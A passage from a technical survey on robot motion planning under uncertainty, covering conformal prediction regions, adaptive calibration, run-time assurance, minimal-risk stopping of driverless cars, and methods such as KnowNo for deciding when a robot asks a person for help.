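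*Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026) reports a milder case of this. It tested predictions of a marble's motion in a labyrinth, where contact with a wall restricts how the marble can move. An existing conformal method gave smaller prediction regions than the paper's new method, but did not reach the required 90% coverage in every contact condition.

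The usual remedy is to calibrate each kind of scene separately, which takes more data. If scenes with running children make up one in 25, collecting 399 of them takes about 10,000 recordings. The engineer also has to think of the category beforehand, and the robot has to recognise it in time. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) reports coverage and region size on nuPlan separately for lane changes, intersections, roundabouts and normal driving. That is more informative than one overall figure, but a category such as "intersection" still groups running children with everybody else.

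Averages can also mislead when a planner uses the regions to certify some plans as safe. If the regions miss in 5% of scenes and the planner issues certificates in half of them, all the misses could fall in that half, and one certificate in ten would be wrong. The *Barrier Function* study counts false certificates as a share of all test scenes, so a reader has to divide that figure by the share of scenes with a certificate to find how often a certificate is wrong.

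People the predictor misses need separate treatment. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) counts a missing prediction as an infinite error during calibration. In operation, it treats the whole area as occupied if a required prediction is invalid. The predictor in the *Barrier Function* study follows at most 12 road users, but calibration measures the car's clearance from every vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle in the recording, so the safety margin grows if the predictor omits a relevant road user. *Predictive Semantic Safety* also notes that coverage applies only to the objects and times included in the calibration.

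### When people react to the robot

Assuming that a robot does not affect the people around it makes testing easier. Lindemann and colleagues collected their pedestrians' movements beforehand, so those pedestrians could not react to the car. Likewise, in recorded traffic such as nuPlan, the driver behind does not brake or sound the horn if the planner squeezes the car into a gap. These tests therefore can't show what happens when the assumption fails.

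Lindemann and colleagues argue that the assumption that a robot's actions don't change how people move holds approximately when a car drives conservatively and in a socially acceptable way, but they acknowledge that it may fail when a robot gets too close to a pedestrian. They suggest enlarging the prediction regions to cover every distribution close to the recorded one, which is a form of ambiguity set. The engineer then has to decide how far from the recorded distribution the regions should cover.

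A failed assumption doesn't always make the robot more dangerous. A pedestrian can react to the robot in ways that the calibration data don't contain, either by stepping out of the way, which leaves more room than predicted, or by freezing in front of it, which leaves less.

Some manoeuvres work only if other people react. Börve and colleagues simulated a lorry that had to change lanes in dense traffic to reach an exit, which required the lorry behind the gap to slow down. Their planner learned from 100 simulated drives how likely the other driver was to brake, depending on where both vehicles were. It completed the lane change within 15 seconds in 77% or 78% of runs, depending on whether the risk limit applied to each step or the whole planning horizon. A planner that guarded against everything the driver might do succeeded in 69%. No planner caused a collision in its 100 runs, but the true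 collision rate could still be up to about 3%.

In Börve and colleagues' other test, two lorries approached a crossing without traffic rules, and the planner had the true probabilities of the other driver's decisions. Over 10,000 simulations, the fully cautious planner never crossed first. With a 5% limit at each step, the planner crossed first in half the runs, reduced its expected cost by 36% and came closer than the minimum distance in 4.9% of runs. With a 5% limit over the whole horizon, it reduced the cost by 29% and came too close in 1.7% of runs. The limit therefore held when the model of the driver was correct, but Börve and colleagues say the guarantee no longer applies once the planner has to learn that model.

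### Regions that adapt during the drive

A difference between the conditions in which engineers collect data and those in which the robot operates is called distribution shift. One response is to adjust the regions during the drive. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use the rule

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

δ is the miss rate the user allows, and δₜ is the rate the planner uses in the quantile formula at step t. The term eₜ is 1 if the person was outside the last region and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the rule reacts. With a 5% target and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers δₜ by 0.95 percentage points, which tends to enlarge the regions. Each success raises it by 0.05 points, so 19 successes cancel one miss. The errors come from the drive itself, so the robot needs no calibration data from elsewhere.

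The guarantee is about the average over time. After T steps, the average coverage falls short of its target by at most

(δ₀ + γ)/(Tγ)

where δ₀ is the starting value. With δ₀ at 5% and γ at 0.01, this is 6/T, so the average is within one percentage point of the target after 600 steps, or five minutes at two steps a second. The bound holds however people behave, even if they react to the robot.

But it allows the misses to come at any time. A 5% miss rate amounts to three minutes in an hour's drive, and all three could occur while the car is passing the same school. The rule also responds to a change only after a region has missed. A useless predictor could meet the target by giving infinitely large regions 95% of the time and no region at all for the rest. Dixit and colleagues avoid infinite regions by capping the radius at the largest physically possible error, given how fast an obstacle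 can accelerate.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses such regions to rule out unsafe actions for a robot whose own position is uncertain. Its worked example has a 5% limit, a γ of 0.0008 and a memory of the last 30 errors. The formula sets the radius to the 30th smallest error, which is the largest in memory. At that γ, it would take 23 misses in a row before the rule required a larger radius than that. Until then, the regions grow only when a larger error enters the memory, and they shrink when that error drops out after 30 steps.

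Dixit and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated drone that had to dodge a frisbee. They compared it with a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that assumes Gaussian errors, and with an earlier robust planner. Each column covers 1,000 simulations with a limit of 2.5%.

| | Adaptive conformal | Kalman filter | Earlier robust planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner found a plan | 83.8% | 97.1% | 87.4% |
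| Frisbee avoided, if there was a plan | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean closest distance | 2.91 | 5.27 | 14.2 |

The adaptive planner let the drone pass much closer to the frisbee, which Dixit and colleagues consider an advantage because it wastes less space. But it failed to find a plan in about one run in six, compared with one in 34 for the Kalman filter. Dixit and colleagues attribute these failures to sudden jumps in the size of the regions when γ is too large. The experiment also did not test the case that motivated the method, in which moving objects react to the drone, because a frisbee does not.

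In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) keep the ordinary method as long as the calibration data seem to fit. The robot compares its first errors with those in the calibration data and finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It then shuffles blocks of old and new errors many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap that large. If chance rarely does, the robot switches to an adaptive rule. The test needs a first batch of errors, so the robot has to drive among people before it can detect that they differ from those in the calibration data. In the paper's examples, the planner avoids obstacles where a simpler one collided, but the paper gives no collision rates.

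### Calibrating on people's reactions

Another approach is to collect calibration data while the robot is driving among people. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes the circular problem this creates. New data change the regions, new regions change how the robot drives, and people then behave differently than they did in the data.

Suppose people in a corridor move aside more abruptly the closer the robot passes. If the robot uses circles with a radius of r metres, the resulting errors require a radius of 0.9 − 0.5r metres. A robot that starts with 0.3 m will measure errors that require 0.75 m. With that radius it keeps farther away, people walk more steadily, and the required radius falls to 0.53 m. The following rounds give 0.64 m and 0.58 m, and the radius settles at 0.6 m. If people react more strongly and the required radius is 1.32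 − 1.2r metres, a robot that starts at 0.5 m goes to 0.72 m, 0.46 m and 0.77 m, and the swings keep growing.

Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, derives conditions under which such repeated calibration converges. In simulations with two or three road users, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal planners. But *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that eventual convergence in this kind of method does not make every round safe. In the corridor, the robot that has just calibrated to 0.53 m will face errors that require 0.64 m, so it may exceed its limit in that round despite having fresh data.

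*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments* aims for a guarantee in every round, using a form of conformal prediction that allows for a bounded change in the errors. If the corridor robot changes its radius by at most 5 cm per round, the errors change by at most 2.5 cm, so adding 2.5 cm to the radius covers the change. But calculating that margin requires knowing how strongly people react to the robot, which is the 0.5 in the formula. Engineers would have to measure this for real pedestrians, and it may differ between a commuter and a child.

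A robot can also simulate people's reactions before it moves. The planner in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) makes a plan, simulates how the crowd would respond, sets the regions from the resulting prediction errors and plans again. The regions therefore account for the robot's influence, but they are only as reliable as the simulated crowd. The planner allows a 5% miss rate at each of five steps, so the guaranteed coverage over a whole plan is 75%.

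### When the robot's own motion is uncertain

Conformal prediction can also measure errors in a model of the robot's own motion. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, plan with an approximate model and use calibration runs to measure how far the robot strays from the model's predictions. For each of 100 calibration problems, with random obstacles, starts and goals, they carry out ten plans and record the largest deviation at any step. The planner enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the goal by a quantile of these 100 numbers. Any ordinary planner can then solve the problem as if the model were exact.

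They tested this on a simulated car that drove 5% to 20% slower than its model predicted, and on a simulated quadrotor with random disturbances and a neural network as its model. The required probability of success ranged from 30% to 90%. In every test, the robots stayed within the margin at least as often as required. For the quadrotor, the share of plans that reached the goal without a collision rose from about 80% at the 30% setting to 100% at the 90% setting. Plans that ignored the model's errors succeeded about 55% of the time on the same problems.

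The planner found a plan less often as the margin grew, especially for the car with the largest speed error. Natraj and colleagues count only the problems for which it found one. They also stress that the guarantee holds on average over problems, not for any particular task, so it has the same weakness as in the example of the crossing with the child. A limit of 10% is loose for a vehicle, and with 100 calibration problems the limit could not be set below about 1%. Using ten plans per problem is a further approximation, because the proof requires the largest deviation over every plan that would work in the model.

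### Diffusion predictors

Many newer predictors are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a plausible trajectory remains. Each run gives one possible future, so the planner has to run the model many times and compare the results to estimate the uncertainty. The people may have moved by the time these runs finish.

In *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026) estimate uncertainty without running the model repeatedly. A diffusion model learns how the likelihood of a trajectory changes when the trajectory shifts slightly. If the likelihood falls steeply on either side of a predicted path, the prediction is fairly certain, and if it falls gently, many nearby paths are almost as likely. They train a small additional network, SCOPE, to turn this steepness into a bell curve for each time step. SCOPE adds less than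 a millisecond to the 12 milliseconds the prediction takes, while drawing many samples can take up to seven times as long in total.

They tested it with a simulated robot in a Y-shaped corridor, where the pedestrians reacted to those around them. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal, and the mean time those runs took with 12 pedestrians.

| Prediction method | 3 pedestrians | 6 | 9 | 12 | Time with 12 |
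|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 72% | 70% | 65% | 8.8 s |
| Constant speed (Kalman filter) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 85% | 10.7 s |
| Diffusion, 256 samples | 99% | 90% | 83% | 87% | 10.7 s |
| SCOPE, not calibrated | 100% | 94% | 86% | 88% | 11.4 s |
| SCOPE, calibrated | 100% | 96% | 93% | 92% | 12.0 s |

With 12 pedestrians, the calibrated version took about 12% longer than the sampling method and succeeded more often. With nine, calibration alone raised the success rate by seven percentage points. The far simpler constant-speed predictor also did better than 256 diffusion samples in the nine-pedestrian case, probably because the robot could use its forecasts immediately.

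Xue and colleagues also ran trials with a real robot arm that moved an object between shelves while a person reached for something nearby. In 30 trials per method, the arm hit the person in 10% of trials with SCOPE and 27% with the better of two sampling methods. It succeeded in 70% of trials with SCOPE and 53% with that sampling method. These are clear improvements, but three collisions in 30 trials is far above any limit a factory would accept.

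SCOPE calibrates its predictions by rescaling the bell curves to fit held-back data as well as possible. This improves the probabilities on average but, unlike conformal calibration, guarantees no particular coverage. Xue and colleagues warn that the curves may be wrong where training data are scarce. *JEPA-Shield* does use conformal regions, combined with diffusion planning, but its example of a lorry with a trailer shows that a guarantee can take up a lot of space. An error of 5° in the predicted angle of a 13.6 m trailer moves its tail sideways by about 1.2 m. Even on a nearly straight path, the region the trailer might occupy can therefore be much wider than the trailer itself, which may leave the planner with no usable path in a narrow lane.

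## What should the system do when no plan meets the limit?

No plan meets the limit when the safety margins take up all the available space, as they might for a lorry and trailer in a narrow lane. Engineers call such a problem infeasible. The warehouse cart, for example, has a standard deviation of 10 cm and a 1% limit for the drive. Even if the step at the crate could use the whole 1%, it would need a margin of 23 cm. If a painted line leaves room for only 20 cm, the chance of hitting the crate is 2.3%, however the planner divides the risk.

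Ono and colleagues give every step the whole limit to speed up their search, and the same method can quickly show that a problem has no solution. If no plan exists even then, no split of the risk will produce one, because the probability of failing somewhere is at least as high as the risk at the worst step. If a plan does exist under these looser limits, the planner should try moving risk between steps before it gives up. Iterative risk allocation can't help here, since it starts from a path that already meets every separate limit. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) describes a variant that moves unused risk to steps that exceed their share, which makes a first acceptable path easier to find.

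Even when no plan meets the limit, the cart would still get past the crate more than 97 times in 100. Changing the model, the limit or the space may make a plan feasible. For example, a better sensor that cut the standard deviation to 8 cm would reduce the risk at the crate to 0.6%. Sometimes a plan that meets the limit exists but the method misses it, because its margins are overcautious or because a tree search runs out of time.

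### The freezing robot

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies the freezing robot problem, in which a planner rates every path forward as unsafe once the surroundings are complex enough, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. This can happen even in crowds that people walk through easily.

This happens partly because predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach. Suppose a robot expects a pedestrian to walk straight on, but with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s in sideways speed. After five seconds, the standard deviation of the pedestrian's sideways position is 1.5 m. A 1% limit then requires a margin of 3.5 m, so one person in the middle of a 4 m corridor blocks it. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) adds that a crowd can hide the landmarks a robot uses to locate itself, which makes the robot's own position uncertain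 too.

One remedy is to plan as if the uncertainty did not grow, since the robot will replan anyway. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, accepts that this works in sparse crowds but argues that even perfect prediction would fail in dense ones. If the robot knew everyone's future path and those paths were fixed, each extra person would leave it less room, until no free path remained. Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can cause trouble, because they would part to let someone through, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed sends the robot around them. In one run, a robot hit a wall while trying to make way.

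Trautman's remedy is to model people and robot as making room for each other. The planner starts with separate predictions for everyone, including the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every time step:

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they keep, and α is between 0.9 and 0.99. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the two are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h. This makes a combination of paths in which the robot runs into two people very unlikely, while one in which they each move half a step aside stays plausible. The robot follows its own path from the most probable combination.

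Trautman compared several planners in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at Caltech, where overhead cameras tracked the diners. With nearly one person per square metre, the most complete version of the cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A noncooperative planner behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

The weakness is that people don't always give way. Trautman rejects a model in which everyone yields to whatever path the robot takes, because it would make the robot "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, evidence that a person is not moving aside eventually outweighs the expectation that they will, and the robot goes round them. But much of that evidence arrives only as the robot gets close. A slow robot in a dining hall can still stop then, but a lorry may not be able to. Lindemann and colleagues also object that planners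 of this kind offer no measurable safety guarantee. The robot can move because the planner makes a less cautious assumption, that people will cooperate, and the calculated risk is only as reliable as that assumption.

Other methods rely less on people's courtesy. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where a robot could get stuck among pedestrians and steers it away early. In *CoopUQ* (2026), several robots share what their sensors detect. In one example, a robot with this shared data avoids a pedestrian coming from behind a corner, while one that relies only on its own sensors reacts too late and collides.

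### What the machine can do by itself

When no plan meets the limit, the planner can ignore cost and look for the plan with the lowest probability of failure. For the cart, that means stopping before the crate, and for the lunar rover described earlier, it means following the recovery policy. But the lowest available risk could be 2% or 40%, so the user still has to decide beforehand what level of risk is unacceptable.

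Another option is to relax a requirement. Suppose a delivery takes 50 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, and may have at most a 1% chance of taking more than an hour. The actual chance is 4.8%. The user could accept that figure or move the deadline to 64 minutes, depending on the customer. Yu, Fang and Williams (2015), in *Resolving Over-Constrained Probabilistic Temporal Problems through Chance Constraint Relaxation*, built a decision aid for such scheduling problems. It finds the source of the risk and, if no schedule meets the limit, helps people repair the problem. A later version, described in *Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty*, lists several possible changes, starting with the one the user would like best. This divides the work sensibly, because people are poor at calculating risk in large problems but know which requirement matters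 least.

A machine that relaxes its own limit needs more care, because the user will go on believing that the original limit holds unless the software records how often it is broken and by how much. Lindemann and colleagues' planner, for instance, could break its distance constraint. McGhan, Murray and colleagues' *A Risk-Aware Architecture for Resilient Spacecraft Operations* describes a stricter system, a simulated Mars rover whose software may change the power allowance but never the risk limit set by the operators. When the rover meets an unexpected obstacle, it drives round it if the power allowance permits. When a motor weakens, the planner relaxes the power allowance and chooses a more conservative route. When the motor fails, no drive fits the risk limit, so the rover stops and contacts the operators.

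The planner can also shorten its horizon, the length of time it plans ahead, because near-term predictions are better. Lindemann and colleagues found it infeasible to plan their simulated car's whole drive at once, but they warn that a horizon can be too short. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. If its planner looks only one second ahead, it may accept a plan that leaves the car 15 m from a wall and still travelling at 20 m/s, and one second later it will have no acceptable plan.

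Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore distinguish states in which the vehicle has not yet crashed from states in which it can still avoid crashing. At a distance d from a wall, a car with speed v and braking deceleration a is in the second group only if

d ≥ v²/2a

The system can keep a backup manoeuvre ready at every step. Before each action, it simulates the action followed by the backup. If the simulated vehicle stays clear of obstacles and ends in a state where it can remain indefinitely, the system takes the action. Otherwise, it carries out the backup it checked one step earlier. A car or a hovering drone can end the manoeuvre at rest, an aeroplane in a holding circle and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. As Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) point out, the vehicle may never need the backup, because its purpose is to show that the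 vehicle can still reach a safe state.

This is the strongest option, because the system always has a plan, provided it had one at the start and its model is right. It slows the vehicle somewhat, because the vehicle can't go anywhere it couldn't stop. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that the longer the backup takes, the less accurate its simulation may be. Under a chance constraint, the backup's own risk must also fit within the limit.

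### Switching to a trusted controller

Run-time assurance applies the same idea to software that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network. The complex controller normally drives, while a simple checker watches the system's state and hands control to a trusted controller when necessary. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, give an exact rule for the switch. If the checker runs every τ seconds and S is the set of safe states, it switches to the trusted controller when

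Reach(x, 2τ) ⊄ S

Reach(x, 2τ) contains every state the system could reach from its current state x within two checking periods, whatever the complex controller does. The trusted controller must be able to keep the system in S indefinitely, starting from any state in S.

Suppose a cart drives towards a wall at its top speed of 2 m/s and needs 1 m to stop, and the checker runs every 0.1 seconds. The checker switches to the trusted controller if the wall is less than 1.4 m away, which allows for the 0.4 m the cart covers in two periods. If the cart is exactly 1.4 m away at one check, the checker doesn't switch until the next, when the cart is 1.2 m away. The trusted controller may take another period to act, which leaves exactly the 1 m needed. With a check every half second, the distance would be 3 m, so a slow checker makes the cart much more cautious.

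Control returns to the complex controller once the system reaches a state from which no action could take it out of S within 2τ. The rule requires knowing only which commands the complex controller can give, not how it works. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), at NASA, describe this kind of switching as an emerging way to use machine-learning software in safety-critical systems.

Desai and colleagues tested the method on a surveillance drone. At high speed, a third-party controller made the drone overshoot turns and hit obstacles. With the checker, the drone stayed safe in simulation and in real flights, even when the complex controller contained bugs. However, the researchers assumed fixed obstacles that were already on the map, no wind and an accurate position estimate. In a crowd, someone can step in front of a moving robot at any time, and if S has to allow for that, the robot may be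 able to do little but stand still.

The complex controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor repeatedly radioed the student to recover. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

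### When stopping creates the danger

For automated road vehicles, the backup ends in what SAE calls the minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that the user or the automated system brings the vehicle to, to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The term refers only to this state, and the vehicle may reach it by pulling off the road or just stopping in the lane. If the car relies on a driver as its backup, the driver may have to bring it to a stop, but a driverless car has to do so by itself.

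Even the minimal-risk option carries some risk, and which option that is depends on the surroundings. Suppose a car's sensor fails on a motorway. Stopping in the lane carries a 1% risk of being hit from behind, while driving 300 m to the hard shoulder with the remaining sensors carries a 0.2% risk. A planner that assigns no risk to a stationary car will stop in the lane, even though that is the riskier option.

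*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) traces several incidents to this assumption that less movement means less risk. San Francisco's transport agency complained in 2023 that robotaxis kept stopping in traffic lanes and blocking buses and trams. That year, about ten stopped at once in North Beach's narrow streets and couldn't clear the road. In Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over in severe weather, as intended, but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, a driverless car in Austin stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance until emergency workers steered it out of the way. Others have stopped in the road during a power cut.

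These cases come from news reports, public hearings and a court case, so they can't show how often stops go wrong or how many crashes stops prevent. Some of the cases are also failures of other kinds. For example, Tandon and colleagues blame a sudden stop for injuries to a pedestrian trapped under a car, but they also report in a table that the car dragged the pedestrian, so it must have moved while the pedestrian was underneath. Pulling over is more dangerous than staying put when a person is under the car.

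The ambulance case shows a gap in the planning methods. Under a limit on the car's own collisions, delaying an ambulance is not a failure, so a plan that blocks an ambulance can have a calculated risk of zero. Engineers can fix part of this without relying on a human supervisor, by ruling out stops on ramps or outside fire stations and by choosing a stopping place before the car needs it. Tandon and colleagues also want cars to understand police gestures and spoken instructions, and to accept remote guidance from people.

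A person has to help when no automatic fallback is acceptable, as when a car is blocking an ambulance and its software cannot work out where to go, or when the fallback is safe but cannot finish the task, as when the Mars rover stopped after its motor failed. The rover can wait hours for an answer from Earth, but the ambulance crew cannot wait even a few minutes, so help may come too late if the car requests it only after it has stopped.

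## How can the system decide when to ask a person?

A request for help takes up someone's time, and the machine may have to wait for an answer that turns out to be wrong. Asking is worthwhile if the expected harm that it avoids is greater than its cost:

H × (pₘ − pₕ) > c

Here H is the harm done by a wrong decision, and c is the loss from asking and waiting. The machine decides wrongly with probability pₘ on its own and pₕ after asking a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites Horvitz, who argued in 1999 for this kind of reasoning about when a system should act and when it should involve its user.

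Suppose a delivery robot has to choose where to cross a road. A wrong choice costs €1,000, and asking a person costs €5. If the robot is wrong 2% of the time and the person 0.5%, asking avoids €15 of expected harm. If the person is wrong 1.8% of the time, asking avoids only €2, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is a person who is wrong 1.5% of the time.

The robot also needs a good estimate of its own error rate. If it wrongly puts that rate at 0.2%, it expects to lose only €2 per decision by deciding alone. Even a perfect adviser could save no more than that, so the robot never asks. It actually loses €20 per decision, whereas asking would have cost €10, including the harm from the person's mistakes.

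pₕ depends on how the person handles the request. If they approve whatever the robot proposes, the error stays at 2% and the €5 is wasted. People also make their own mistakes, as when a remote assistant gave a driverless car a wrong answer about a school bus.

The robot can do much better if it knows which choices are hard. Suppose it is wrong in 0.2% of easy choices, which make up 90% of the total, and in 18.2% of hard ones, so its overall error rate is still 2%. Deciding alone costs an average of €20 per choice, and always asking costs €10. Asking only about the hard choices costs €2.80, if the person is still wrong about only 0.5% of those.

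### Planning for a slow answer

Waiting also costs money. If each minute of delay adds €2, the robot in the first example gains from asking only if the answer arrives within five minutes. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) therefore have the system plan a sequence of transfers of control, each with a time limit. A car might give one operator ten seconds to decide, give a second operator ten seconds if the first doesn't decide, and pull over if neither does.

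Wang and colleagues study software agents that lack a piece of information, such as a detail of a purchase. The agent can search old records, ask its user, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The user is available in any period with probability a. While the question is pending, the agent can go on searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer. If it has no other work, another search is worthwhile when

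q × (η + w/a) > s

where q is the chance that the search succeeds, η is the cost of the user's time, w is the cost of each period of delay, and s is the cost of a search. With η and w at 1, a at 0.5 and s at 0.1, the agent should keep searching as long as its chance of success is above 3.3%.

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent should sometimes ask sooner when it has plenty of other work, because the user can answer while the agent works, whereas a search would interrupt the work. The same reasoning suggests that a driverless car should send its question while it is still driving towards a blocked road, and cancel the question if the road clears.

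### Handing over the wheel

When a person has to take over the driving, the car also has to get their attention. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy* (Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues) describes a plan that specifies when the machine should request a supervisor's attention and when it should transfer control. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) splits the problem into two levels.

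The upper level plans the route. Its state is the car's location and who is driving, and its action is the next turn and who should drive afterwards. The lower level manages each handover as a POMDP. The car cannot directly observe whether the driver is paying attention, so it keeps a belief about this, based on sensors such as an eye tracker. At each moment it can send a message, wait or abandon the attempt. A continuous alarm is more effective than a blinking light but also more annoying, so it carries a larger penalty. The lower level gives the planner a probability that each handover will succeed, and the planner uses these probabilities to choose the route. It may then be worth avoiding a road that leaves too little time to alert a distracted driver.

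Wray (2019) proves in *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* that under the best policy the car never ends up driving on a road it can't handle. If the driver hasn't responded when time runs out, the car pulls over. The proof assumes that the car can always pull over safely, which was not true of the robotaxis that blocked traffic in San Francisco and Austin.

Wray simulated drives in ten American cities, where the car could drive itself only on main roads. On its own, the car could reach its destination in three of the cities. With a driver to take over, it reached the destination in all ten, and its share of the driving ranged from 0% in Seattle to 95% in Boston. The driver mostly gained time to do something else. In nine cities the shared trips took at most 15% longer than the driver's own route, but in Chicago they took 43% longer. The driver in these tests was a model, and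 Wray left experiments with people for later.

### Learning how much autonomy to use

Wray's planner knows beforehand which roads the car can handle. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that learns what it can handle from people's reactions. For each situation it chooses an action and one of four levels of autonomy: a person does the job, a person approves the action first, a person watches and can override it, or the robot acts alone. The robot estimates how likely people are to approve, refuse or override each action, and it looks for the plan with the lowest total cost, including people's time. The highest level does not always have the lowest cost, because frequent overrides can take more effort than approvals. The robot needs permission before it tries a level it is not yet allowed to use.

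In one simulation, a robot repeatedly made the same delivery across a campus. It had to use pedestrian crossings, some with poor visibility, and doors whose colours meant different things in different buildings. At first it could handle these obstacles only with a person's approval or by letting the person take over. The table shows how it carried out its actions.

| Level of autonomy | First run | Run 25 | Run 100 | Run 150 |
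|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person does it | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| A person approves it first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| A person watches | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| The robot acts alone | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By run 150 the robot had stopped asking for approval, after about 275 reactions from people. In another simulation, a car had to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. It could ask for approval before pulling out, but once in the oncoming lane it could not safely stop and wait, so a person had to watch and be ready to take over. After fewer than 60 reactions, the car chose the best level in almost 90% of situations.

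Basich and colleagues prove that such a system eventually finds the level that best meets its planning objective in every situation, if it encounters each situation often enough and people's reactions settle into a stable pattern. But it learns what people will allow, which may differ from what it can do safely. A supervisor who approved every request, for example, would teach the robot to stop asking. The system can also miss rare failures. Even if none of 275 actions goes wrong, the true error rate could be about 1%, and at that rate asking would still be worthwhile in the road-crossing example if the person were nearly always right.

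A gap in the robot's model can have the opposite effect. Basich and colleagues describe a robot that can push doors open but cannot pull them open, and cannot tell push doors from pull doors. The person's approvals and refusals are correct but look random to the robot, so it may keep relying on people at doors it could open itself.

### KnowNo and ambiguous instructions

Sometimes the machine has the skill but doesn't know what the user wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that has to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The paper's system, KnowNo, is for robots that plan with a large language model. The model writes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then scores each option between 0 and 1.

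These scores are not reliable probabilities, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, the method described earlier for drawing regions around pedestrians, to produce a set of actions. KnowNo calculates a cut-off score from about 400 examples with known correct answers, then keeps every option that reaches it. If only one option is left, the robot acts. If several are left, it asks the person to choose. With a cut-off of 0.2, for instance, the robot asks when the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, but acts when the scores are 0.90 and 0.06.

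The user chooses a failure rate ε, and the set contains the correct action with probability at least 1 − ε. The robot therefore completes at least a 1 − ε share of new tasks of the same kind, with 99% confidence that the calibration examples were representative enough. For a task with several steps, KnowNo uses the lowest score of any correct step as the score for the whole sequence, so it doesn't have to divide ε among the steps. The guarantee assumes the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action.

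In one test, a real robot in an office kitchen had to pick up items from a counter and sometimes put them away or throw them out, with a target success rate of 85%. The "summed scores" method selects options from the highest score down until their scores add up to a threshold, which Ren and colleagues set to match KnowNo's planning success.

| Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Runs with a request |
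|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Summed scores | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo's plans met the target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. In a harder test with several steps and a target of 75%, it completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at some point in 92% of those runs. The planner was PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023, so these rates don't show how current models would perform.

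Many of the requests in the kitchen were unnecessary. Asking raised the share of correct plans from 62% to 87%, so about 25 of the 67 requests in every hundred runs corrected a wrong plan. In most of the others, the robot's first choice was already right. If people had answered 5% of the requests wrongly, the share of correct plans would have fallen to about 84%, just below the target.

Later work has focused on reducing the number of requests. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner further to leave a single action in the set more often, and reports substantially fewer requests than with ordinary training. The method still depends on the person to choose the correct action.

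*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) finds that robots ask too often when poor scores cause conformal prediction to make the sets too large. Its planner predicts the outcome of each possible behaviour and describes it in words. It then works out what the user might want, such as a block in the left or the right hole, and judges the behaviours separately for each possibility. The robot asked less often while the sets still usually contained the right answer, and it was less overconfident about tasks beyond its ability. It matters whether the instruction is unclear or the robot lacks a skill, because telling a robot which hole to use doesn't help if it cannot grip the block. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists related research, including a method that separates ambiguity from difficulty.

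### One operator and many robots

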